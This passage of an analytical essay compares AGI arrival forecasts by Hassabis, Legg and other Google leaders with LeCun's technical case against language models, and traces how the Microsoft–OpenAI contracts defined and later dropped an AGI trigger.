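| April 2026 | "A very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| July 2026 | "Probably only a few short years away" | None |
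| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

### How far the dates moved

In January 2026, Hassabis estimated that AGI was "five to ten years" away, a range whose midpoint is July 2033. By October 2026 his estimate was "two to three years", which has a midpoint of April 2029. Measured by midpoints, his estimate moved four years and three months earlier in nine months.

Between January and October, the expected wait until the midpoint fell by five years, from seven and a half years to two and a half. Nine months of that drop came from the passage of time, and the other four years and three months came from a change in the estimate.

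That figure is probably too high because it depends on the looser of his two January estimates. Measured from even odds at the end of 2030, the move to April 2029 is only about 20 months. His answer to Stebbings supports the smaller figure. If Hassabis had expected in January that AGI would arrive in mid-2033, he would have had to move his date by years before April, but he said in April that his view had not changed much. His May estimate was still centred on 2030, the year he and Legg had arrived at two decades in advance. The clearest revision came between May and October, when the centre of his range moved a little over a year earlier.

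His ranges also narrowed, from five years ("five to ten years") to two ("2030 plus or minus a year") and then one ("two to three years"). A forecaster would need very good information to place an unprecedented invention within a one-year range. The accounts of the October interview include no probability for the range, so he may have meant it as a rough guide. At Stanford he had criticised some of his peers for being "way too certain" in their statements about AI.

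Shane Legg's predicted wait for AGI fell from about 17 years at the end of 2011 to five in 2023 because he kept the same date. Aigazine describes a probability curve that Legg published in 2009, in which the most likely date for AGI was in the mid-2020s and the average, pulled later by a long tail of late dates, was about 2028. At the end of 2011 he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and he stood by this in 2023, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There’s a 50% Chance We’ll Hit AGI*.

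A forecaster can become more optimistic about AGI without changing the predicted date. Suppose that Legg's original forecast gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 50% chance by 2028. Once 2025 had ended without AGI, only 10 of the remaining 60 percentage points would fall before 2028, so the chance of AGI by then would drop to about 17%. A forecaster who still says 50% must have seen progress that made him more optimistic about the next few years. The 40% is only an illustration, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who keeps the same date as it gets closer.

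Hassabis's remark about "updating nearer and nearer" also raises the question of whether he is reacting too slowly to the evidence. A forecaster who expects to move his date earlier next year should move it now, because he already has reason to think it is too late. A long run of revisions in the same direction would suggest this problem, but two or three are too few to show it, since a careful forecaster could be surprised by good progress several times in a row. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the trend that Hassabis will soon say "one year".

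Hassabis's October estimate also removed most of his disagreement with Amodei over dates. Amodei's remarks in February implied a 50% chance of powerful AI by about early 2029, and the middle of Hassabis's range is now April 2029. Hassabis's definition is more demanding, so he could now be called the more optimistic of the two.

### The reasons he gave

Hassabis explained his estimate most fully in May. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he attributed it to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. He told Semafor that agents were starting to work, that coding was "starting to work properly" and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. At Stanford, he said several things he had expected to take longer had already arrived, though he did not list them.

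He was more cautious about AI that improves itself. He described what was happening as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. He described only this help for human engineers when he gave his May estimate, so it seems to depend less than Amodei's dates do on models building their successors. He also told Stebbings that computing power was the main bottleneck, partly because researchers have to test each new idea at a reasonable scale before they can trust it in a large model.

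Hassabis explained the later and larger change much less. He offered no technical reason in the July essay, which he wrote mainly to propose an American standards body that would test the most advanced models before release. The accounts of the October interview quote his new estimate but mention no particular result that led him to it. The Paper's reporter suggested that one basis was progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, but Hassabis did not give this reason himself. Isomorphic had raised $2.1 billion in May and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. Its progress would be a weak reason to shorten the estimate, because Isomorphic builds specialised systems for chemistry and biology, and a system can become very good at predicting how a drug binds to a protein without becoming more general.

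Hassabis ended Google's conference in May by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Axios that he had chosen terms that were "a little bit provocative" so that governments and economists would prepare. That aim gives him a reason to stress early dates. However, he kept 2030 as his central estimate in the same interview, so the wish to provoke seems to have affected his wording more than his estimate. An effect on his estimate is harder to rule out in October, when he gave a nearer date and fewer reasons.

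His dates also depend on companies continuing to race each other. He told the Stanford audience that he would have preferred to develop AGI in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that this might have delayed it by ten years. The standards body he proposed in July could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the risks became serious enough. Like Amodei, he might in some circumstances want governments to postpone the date he is forecasting.

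### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed what he calls the Einstein test to check for scientific creativity, the most demanding part of his definition. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* traces it to an interview in Bangalore on 17 February 2026. Researchers would train a model only on knowledge that existed before a chosen year, then see whether it could make Einstein's later discoveries by itself. The test wouldn't work on an ordinary model because its training data already includes relativity.

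Reports differ on the cut-off year. PCMag, covering Hassabis's stage interview at Google's conference in May, gives 1901 as the cut-off and the discoveries Einstein began publishing in 1905 as the target. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) also gives 1901 for the October interview. Kanchwala gives 1911, with the general theory of relativity of 1915 as the target. The May interview is the best source for the version Hassabis now uses, so the cut-off is 1901. The 1911 version is also coherent, because it has a different target.

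The choice of cut-off matters because each version tests a different discovery. A model with a 1901 cut-off would have Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and the results of experiments that had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the "ether" that supposedly carried light. It would have to work out that measurements of time and distance depend on the observer's motion. A model with a 1911 cut-off would already have that result, along with Einstein's early work on the link between gravity and acceleration. It would still have to explain gravity as the curvature of space and time, which is a very hard problem, but Einstein's early work would show it where to look.

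Either version would be difficult to run fairly. A modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer, and so could leading questions from a researcher who knows it. Far less text exists from before 1901 than developers use to train a modern model, so a model might fail because it had too little training data. The test also covers only one rare ability. Almost every physicist alive in 1905 would have failed it, and a system that passed might still be unreliable at ordinary office work.

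Still, outsiders can use the test to check part of Hassabis's forecast, while they have no similar way to check Altman's year-end prediction. Most of the texts are public, and a group outside Google could train the model. In May, Hassabis said that existing systems "clearly can't" pass, but that he saw no reason why future ones wouldn't. If he holds to both his definition and his October dates, he should expect a system that can pass by about October 2029. Zaruko agrees that this is the right test but concludes that AGI will need scientific breakthroughs that nobody has made and could be decades away. Their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will become able to form new theories.

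### Other forecasts inside Google

Legg's more recent statements show that much of the apparent disagreement at DeepMind came from different definitions of AGI. In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" would also be capable of exceptional achievements, such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

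Full AGI is close to what Hassabis means by AGI. Legg's estimate for it, three to six years after 2028, is 2031 to 2034, which is within the 2031 to 2036 range Hassabis gave at Davos. At the start of 2026, someone could have reported that Legg expected AGI in 2028 and Hassabis expected it in the 2030s, although they roughly agreed. By October, Hassabis expected full AGI at about the time for which Legg had given even odds of minimal AGI. Hassabis's new estimate for full AGI was therefore about two to six years earlier than Legg's previous one. Legg may have shortened his own dates since.

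Google's most senior figures have also given different answers. At the company's developer conference in May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that AGI would arrive before 2030, while Hassabis said just after. The following month Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told Lex Fridman that he thought it would come slightly after 2030. Pichai also said that people keep changing what counts as AGI, and that progress by 2030 would be dramatic whether or not anyone used the term. He described current systems as "artificial jagged intelligence", because they could do impressive work and still make trivial mistakes.

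In mid-2025, the AGI estimates of Hassabis, Pichai and Brin differed by perhaps a few years, and Hassabis was closer to Pichai. Since October 2026, Hassabis has agreed with Brin, giving a range that ends before 2030.

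## The technical argument over language models

Hassabis, Pichai and Brin can limit their disagreement to a few years because they expect roughly the same technology to produce AGI. LeCun rejects that assumption. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that the industry had staked hundreds of billions of dollars on language models reaching human-level intelligence, which he called "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). If he is right, it hardly matters how carefully Amodei or Altman worked out a date, because more computing power would only improve a kind of system that can't reach human-level intelligence.

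He makes three independent arguments, based on what text leaves out, how language models write, and what planning requires. Evidence from 2026 has weakened some of them much more than others.

### Text and sight

In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) compared the amount of data used to train a language model with the amount a small child sees. His example model was trained on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (words or pieces of words) at two bytes each, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. LeCun counted two million fibres in the optic nerves and assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second, for a total of about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, some 50 times as much as the model's text.

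In a 2026 interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun allowed each fibre only one byte a second, which lowers the child's total to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. Developers now train large models on roughly that much text, so the child's fiftyfold advantage disappears. LeCun still concluded that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone. That conclusion never depended much on the ratio, since it didn't change when the ratio fell from 50 to about one.

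Byte counts are a poor measure of learning because most of what the eye receives in one second repeats the second before, whereas people write text to record things worth knowing. People who are blind from birth also learn to reason and plan, with far less sensory data. They still touch and move through the world, so LeCun could still make the weaker claim that a mind needs some contact with physical things.

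Developers have also stopped relying on text alone. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current models learn effectively from text, images and video but still lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect. He now objects mainly to how the models learn.

### Errors that build up

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In the Harvard slides, LeCun supposed that every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

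P(correct) = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting *e* to 0.1% gives roughly the same odds for answers ten times as long, so an answer of 10,000 tokens is still almost certain to be wrong. LeCun concluded that language models were "doomed" and that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

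Multiplying the same number *n* times assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. LeCun does not state this assumption on the slide, and it describes most writing poorly. Many tokens are nearly certain once the sentence has begun, and mistakes are concentrated at the few points where the model has to make a choice. If a 1,000-token answer contains ten such points, each with a 1% risk of error, and the other tokens carry no risk, the answer is correct about 90% of the time.

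The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. If a model makes an error at 1% of its tokens but corrects 99% of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.01%, and it gets the 1,000-token answer right about 90% of the time. The probability of a correct answer still falls as the answer gets longer, but human mathematicians face the same problem with long proofs and manage it by checking their work.

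### Planning

LeCun made his fullest case in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. He argues that a system with a world model can plan because it can predict the state that each possible action would lead to. Given a goal state, the system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result comes closest to that goal.

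LeCun's Harvard slides give the example of travelling from an office at New York University to Paris. The traveller has to reach an airport, which means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street. The higher levels of the plan cover more time in less detail, and nobody plans the whole trip as a series of muscle movements. A language model produces one token at a time, and LeCun argues that it has no such plan to search through.

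He knows that newer systems do more than this. Some generate many candidate answers and use a second neural network to pick the best. He told Manyika that this was a very primitive form of search and that these systems "are no longer pure LLMs". Many also write out intermediate steps before they answer, a method called chain-of-thought. Gamble quotes him calling it "a very, very inefficient way" of getting such systems to approach reasoning.

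These qualifications narrow his conclusion. Amodei and Altman base their forecasts on products that write out their reasoning, run programs and check the results, so a limit on pure language models does not apply directly to those products. LeCun can reply that such additions are too inefficient to reach human level. But a company can sometimes make up for inefficiency by spending more, and OpenAI and Anthropic are spending a great deal.

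He also objects to how the models are trained. Developers improve them by paying experts to write good answers, but people can ask an unlimited number of questions, and the cost keeps rising. A model may therefore seem very capable on common questions but fail on an unusual version of an easy one. This is similar to the jaggedness Pichai described, and it is easier to test than a claim about what the models understand.

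### Predicting without the pixels

LeCun wants AI systems to predict in an abstract form instead of predicting the next word. He told Gamble that he had worked on learning from video for more than 15 years and essentially failed for the first ten, because he was trying to predict every pixel. He gave the example of a pen balanced on someone's hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall once the person lets go, but not in which direction, so a system that has to produce the exact next frame wastes effort on details nobody could know.

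His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), dates from 2022. One part, the encoder, turns what the system observes now into a compact representation, and does the same for what it observes later. A second part, the predictor, tries to get from the earlier representation to the later one, given the action taken in between. In symbols, if *x* is the present, *y* the future and *a* the action, training makes the distance

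D( Enc(*y*), Pred( Enc(*x*), *a*, *z* ) )

as small as possible. The extra variable *z* stands for whatever about the future the present does not determine, such as the direction of the pen. The encoder is free to drop details that nobody can predict. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and volume and ignores the position of every molecule.

However, if the encoder gives the same output for every input, the predictor is always right but has learned nothing, a failure that researchers call collapse. To prevent this, LeCun proposes training the system so that the representations of present and future each carry as much information as possible, while the prediction error and the information in *z* stay small. Without the limit on *z*, the predictor could get the answer from it.

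AMI Labs has so far published little that would let outsiders judge the idea. Its first funding round, in March 2026, valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money. In June it had about a dozen staff and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Two papers from LeCun's research circle had come out in late May. One proved a formal result about what the architecture can learn, and the other tested current world models and found them brittle. In July, LeCun said that the company's video models could spot physically impossible events (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). Spotting such events, like a ball passing through a wall, is a sensible early test of a world model, but running a factory would require far more.

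FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* notes that the theory papers came without any models for others to try. Its author, who admits to believing in language models, expects a first public release around May 2028. He gives a 15% chance that a world model from AMI Labs will beat the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. He also notes that Alexandre LeBrun, the company's chief executive, calls world models a complement to language models, not a replacement. LeCun, the executive chairman, describes the rivalry in much more hostile terms.

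### LeCun's own dates

LeCun told Manyika there was "no question" that machines would one day match people in every domain, after "a few conceptual breakthroughs". The dates he has given are for earlier milestones. He predicted on a podcast that the industry would recognise the shift away from language models by early 2027, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. According to FutureSearch, he told the BBC in July that AMI Labs would refine its model until the end of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027.

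*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese survey of AGI forecasts from late October, has the latest summary of LeCun's position. It says that in his best case, his side may be able to prove within five years that it is on the right path, but it does not say when he made the remark. Five years from October 2026 is October 2031, and by then his side would have evidence for a method, with human-level AI presumably still to come. That puts LeCun at least two years later than Hassabis's latest range, even if everything goes well for AMI Labs.

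His technical arguments, even if correct, show only that language models will not lead to AGI. They don't establish this date, because the time another approach would take depends on how quickly researchers find the ideas it needs. They also don't show that AGI is far away, since someone could find a better method next year.

### One or two more breakthroughs

Hassabis takes a position between LeCun's and Amodei's. In his second Davos talk, in January 2026, he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" before AGI. According to Kahn, he said that today's systems need many examples to learn what a person can learn from a few. They also do not learn continually, so a model will repeat a mistake unless somebody retrains it or gives it a reminder. He also wanted better long-term memory, reasoning and planning.

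Hassabis's list overlaps heavily with LeCun's, and both men expect to need new ideas. But Hassabis would add the missing abilities to systems descended from today's, while LeCun wants to start from a different foundation and use language as an interface to it. Google DeepMind is already working on its own world models. Gamble describes one of them, Genie 3, which generates interactive scenes that a user can move through, including the images that LeCun would leave out.

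Hassabis's list explains why he expected a longer wait than Amodei did, but not how much longer. Suppose, using an invented rate for illustration, that breakthroughs of the right kind arrive at random, on average once every three years. The chance of at least one within three years is about 63%, and the chance of at least two is about 26%. At that rate, his October estimate of two to three years is reasonable if one breakthrough is missing and optimistic if two are, and "maybe" leaves open the possibility that none is. Nobody has a good estimate of the real rate, partly because researchers often recognise a breakthrough only years afterwards.

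### The reply from Anthropic and OpenAI

Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI accept that the models have had such weaknesses, but expect to remove them by extending present methods. The most important method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. LeCun and Manyika explain that this suits programming and mathematics well because a computer can run a program or check a proof without a human expert. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that accuracy in competition mathematics rose steadily with more of this training and with more computing time for each answer.

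Tools help with the remaining problems. An agent that can run code can detect when a step has failed and try another, which helps keep errors from accumulating. It can also keep notes in files to partly make up for its missing memory, and read examples and instructions as part of the task. In his February interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei argued that the lack of continual learning might not be a barrier, because models already know so much and can take in a large amount of new material while they work.

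Notes don't fully replace learning, though. A new employee who reads a client's file knows the facts, but after a year also has a feel for the client that nobody wrote down. It isn't yet clear whether AI needs this unwritten knowledge to do most jobs, and Amodei's dates rest on the assumption that it mostly doesn't. His argument is also strongest for work that a machine can check, as his own doubts about hard-to-check work imply.

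### The results of 2026

In 2026, AI settled several of the best-known open questions in mathematics. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was found with AI. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar reported that the main result has a computer-checked proof.

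Software agents also took on much longer jobs, often finishing work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days.

| Claim | Made by | After the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
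| Language models are not good at reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools | LeCun, March 2024 | Refuted for systems built on them |
| Errors make long outputs fail | LeCun, March 2024 | Refuted where the system can check its work |
| Models trained mainly on text lack physical skill | LeCun, throughout | Untouched |
| AGI needs better reasoning and planning | Hassabis, January 2026 | Largely achieved in mathematics and software, open elsewhere |
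| AGI needs continual learning and long-term memory | Hassabis, January 2026 | Untouched |
| AGI must be able to propose new theories | Hassabis, throughout | Mostly untouched |
| More training, reinforcement learning and tools will close the gaps | Anthropic and OpenAI | Confirmed where a machine can check the answer, open elsewhere |

The Bun project shows how poorly the error formula describes practice. At ten tokens a line, the program is more than five million tokens long. Under the formula, a model would need an error rate of about one in eight million tokens to have a 50% chance of writing it without a mistake. An agent doesn't need that accuracy, because it can compile the program, run its tests and fix whatever fails.

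LeCun has changed his position on mathematics. His 2024 slides listed it among the things language models were not good for, though they credited the models with helping to write code. By 2026 he was telling Gamble that coding and mathematics were the two domains where language models work well, because manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning in both. In Seoul he said that outside mathematics and software, AI only replays knowledge humanity has already accumulated (박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). His explanation is plausible, but he gave it after the models had succeeded. A sceptic who reclassifies each problem as easy once it is solved can never be proved wrong, so it is more useful to ask what LeCun still thinks language models cannot do.

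He does still rule some things out. In Seoul he said that no robot could yet do what a ten-year-old can do without any training (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He added that there were no level-five self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere in any conditions, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. Driverless taxis do carry passengers in several cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen. AI's success in proving theorems in topology doesn't show that a robot can load a dishwasher, because some tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse, which researchers have known for decades and call Moravec's paradox.

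LeCun also told the Seoul audience that any system acting in the real or digital world must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. The software agents cast doubt on the claim about the digital world. Either they predict consequences well enough, or they don't need to because programming mistakes are usually easy to detect and undo. An agent can change the code, run a test and undo the change if the test fails. It can't use the same trial and error on a chemical reactor or a patient, so LeCun's argument is much stronger there.

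Whether physical skill should delay a forecast depends on the forecaster's definition. LeCun's examples count against Hassabis's October estimate because Hassabis includes working robots in AGI. They matter less to Amodei's forecast, since his definition of "powerful AI" requires it to direct laboratory equipment and robots but not to have a body.

The results are less clear as a test of invention. People posed the unit distance, Riemann and Poincaré problems, and Hassabis's complaint was that AI does not propose such questions or come up with new theories. Solving an old problem can require new ideas, so the distinction is not sharp. But finding the right question is a different skill that nobody has a way to check automatically, and the Einstein test would come closer to measuring it.

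LeCun accepts that AI is good at coding and mathematics, the main skills in Amodei's feedback loop. This concedes more about AGI's arrival date than he may have meant to. If language models can write the code for AI research and do much of its mathematics, they could speed up the search for the world models that LeCun thinks are missing. They might then bring human-level AI closer without ever reaching that level themselves. He could answer that the search lacks ideas more than programmers, a claim about how AI research works that companies can begin to measure.

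### The split at Meta

LeCun first had this argument inside Meta. He told his Davos audience that the company's decision to concentrate on language models, and to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres for them, contributed to his departure. According to Kahn, LeCun had become unpopular there because he did not see such models as a path to human-level AI, let alone to the superintelligence that Mark Zuckerberg wanted. Dina reports him as saying that Zuckerberg had supported his research but that the two disagreed about the company's direction.

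According to French Tech Journal, LeCun says he had no technical influence on Llama, Meta's family of language models, despite his title of chief AI scientist. Llama's results therefore don't test his ideas. In 2025 Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the company committed further to the approach LeCun rejected.

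In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He expected the rest of the decade to determine whether it would serve individuals or replace large parts of the workforce. The letter gives no arrival date and no technical argument against LeCun's objections. The next month, Wang told staff in a memo that "superintelligence is coming" and reorganised the division around research, products and infrastructure. He had been clearer about what the word meant before he joined Meta. *Superintelligence Strategy*, his March 2025 paper with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, gives the usual definition.

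Their statements are evidence of where Meta decided to invest, but much weaker evidence that LeCun is wrong. Meta also kept some connection to his approach. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta planned to partner with his new company but not invest in it.

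## Microsoft's contracts and its leaders' doubts about declaring AGI

Meta's spending shows which technology Zuckerberg chose, but not when he expects it to reach human level. By contrast, from July 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI made certain rights and payments depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

A contract can be better evidence of what a company expects than an interview, because the company loses money if it misjudges the future. But the AGI clause, as commentators call these terms, exposed Microsoft both to the risk that OpenAI might build AGI and to the risk that it might declare it had done so when it hadn't. A clause that protects Microsoft against a false declaration doesn't show when Microsoft expects AGI.

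### What Microsoft stood to lose

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In its announcement, OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing power and would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would be void if OpenAI achieved AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that this was probably an easy concession at the time, since few investors in 2019 would have paid much to insure against AGI.

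The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman over the future of OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item from the trial, the agreement is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This wording is nearly the same as that of OpenAI's charter and equally vague.

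TechRepublic reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* that only OpenAI's board could declare AGI. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, and that its only risk was that the board would decide the AI could outsmart humans and end that access. The Decoder, however, cites a source who said Microsoft would keep access to everything developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Both accounts come from The Information's reporting. The first fits later events better, because Microsoft bargained in 2025 for explicit rights to technology developed after AGI, and it would have had little need to do so if it already had them.

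### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the older test, which required AI to outperform humans at most valuable work.

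OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it had then earned a hypothetical $20 billion a year, its total profits would have reached $100 billion at the end of 2033. A month after the report, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive by January 2029, before OpenAI expected to complete its first profitable year. The two dates can be reconciled because the test required systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, and OpenAI could have argued that a new model had this ability long before it earned them. More likely, Altman had another kind of AGI in mind.

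The test is easier to apply than the charter's definition because accountants can measure profit, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company with a modest model and a good advertising business might pass, while one that built AGI and sold it cheaply might fail. Reuters describes a similar compromise in catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass the risk of a hurricane to investors. After vague terms led to expensive disputes, including one that lasted five years, issuers moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a named location. Insurers and investors can agree on the wind speed, even though it doesn't measure the damage to houses.

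### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025 the companies ended the board's sole power to declare AGI. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. In a joint podcast, Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, showed that they did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for it.

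Microsoft gained the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI built after reaching AGI. It also became free to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. But once the panel verified AGI, Microsoft's licence would stop being exclusive. Azure, its cloud-computing business, would no longer be the only cloud service allowed to host the interface that other companies use to build software on OpenAI's models. OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft, which would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Otherwise, it would keep that access through 2030.

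Early verification would therefore have helped OpenAI. Reuters put Microsoft's share at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI would have kept about $2 billion more of every $10 billion in sales. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so its share of that extra income would have offset about 27 cents of each dollar it lost.

According to testimony in the Musk trial reported by Quartz (2026), Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and collected about $9.5 billion in revenue from the relationship. It valued its stake at about $135 billion in October 2025. As a licensee, Microsoft had reason to want AGI verified late, but as a part-owner it had reason to want OpenAI's technology to improve quickly. The worst case was a premature declaration, because Microsoft would have lost the payments without owning part of anything more valuable.

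The October terms are the best evidence in the contracts that Microsoft took AGI seriously. The panel already protected Microsoft against a false declaration, so the rights it obtained for the period after AGI were useful mainly if OpenAI built AGI before 2032. Microsoft did not necessarily expect AGI by then. It may have wanted the rights as insurance against an event to which it gave a 10% chance.

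### The end of the trigger

The process remained in force for six months. On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, the same day. On 27 April the two companies published a revised agreement. Microsoft (2026) wrote that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to it would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

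The announcement does not use the term AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took its phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended. A news report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, called the phrase an apparent reference to the clause and noted that the companies had not disclosed the size of the cap. The companies also did not say what had happened to the panel or to Microsoft's access to research methods. Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer triggered anything suggests that those conditions were also dropped.

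| Terms | How the companies would establish AGI | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | OpenAI's board declares it | Commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Access to new technology, though reports conflict |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusivity, the revenue share and access to research methods |
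| April 2026 | No process announced | Nothing in the published terms |

In October the companies had named no end to OpenAI's revenue share payments except verified AGI. On the published terms, the revision replaced that unknown date with a fixed one, the end of 2030. Leaving the other terms aside, this change favoured OpenAI only if the panel would have verified AGI after 2030. Verification at the end of 2034 would have meant four more years of payments than the revised terms require, while verification at the end of 2028 would have meant two fewer.

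Without knowing the size of the cap, outsiders can't infer from the deal how likely OpenAI's leaders thought AGI was by a given date, or whether they privately expected it later than they said in public. Altman said in August that OpenAI would have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he had thought in April that there was an even chance a panel would agree by then, he would have expected the trigger to be worth at least two years of payments, half of the four years from 2027 to 2030. But OpenAI received the cap and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's rivals in return, and these may have been worth more. Altman may also have doubted that a panel would agree with him about what counts as AGI.

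### Why Brockman could say it

By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, saying so could not end Microsoft's revenue share or licence, and it gained OpenAI nothing from Microsoft. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because they neither harm the speaker nor commit him to anything. Under the October terms, experts would have had to accept or reject a formal declaration of AGI, but the April revision ended that arrangement, the only one that would have forced anyone to check the claim.

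An informal remark would probably have been safe even before April. Reuters notes that Altman said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025, when the panel process was in force, and neither company treated this as a declaration. After the April change, OpenAI's president could answer a direct question about a formal declaration by saying that nothing depended on it. Siegler thought the clause made OpenAI partly to blame for how loaded the term had become.

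Another contract may still have given OpenAI a reason to want AGI recognised. Reuters cites a report by The Information that a large part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. Directions on Microsoft puts Amazon's planned investment at $50 billion. If the report is right, AGI would have brought OpenAI money from Amazon as well as ending its payments to Microsoft. Brockman's answer implies that no such condition remained by September, though he was answering a question at a press briefing and may have been thinking only of Microsoft.

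Altman also told CNBC, after the Amazon deal, that OpenAI was no longer signing agreements that end at AGI, because AGI was a "near-term thing". A company would do this if it sincerely expected AGI soon, since no partner wants a contract that is about to expire, but also if it only wanted to reassure its investors.

### Nadella's growth test

While the AGI clause was in force, Nadella had a financial reason to discourage OpenAI from declaring AGI, and he did so publicly. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview with Patel, he described the industry claiming an AGI milestone for itself as "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". Benchmark hacking means tuning a system to score well on a test without making it more useful. Nadella said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%".

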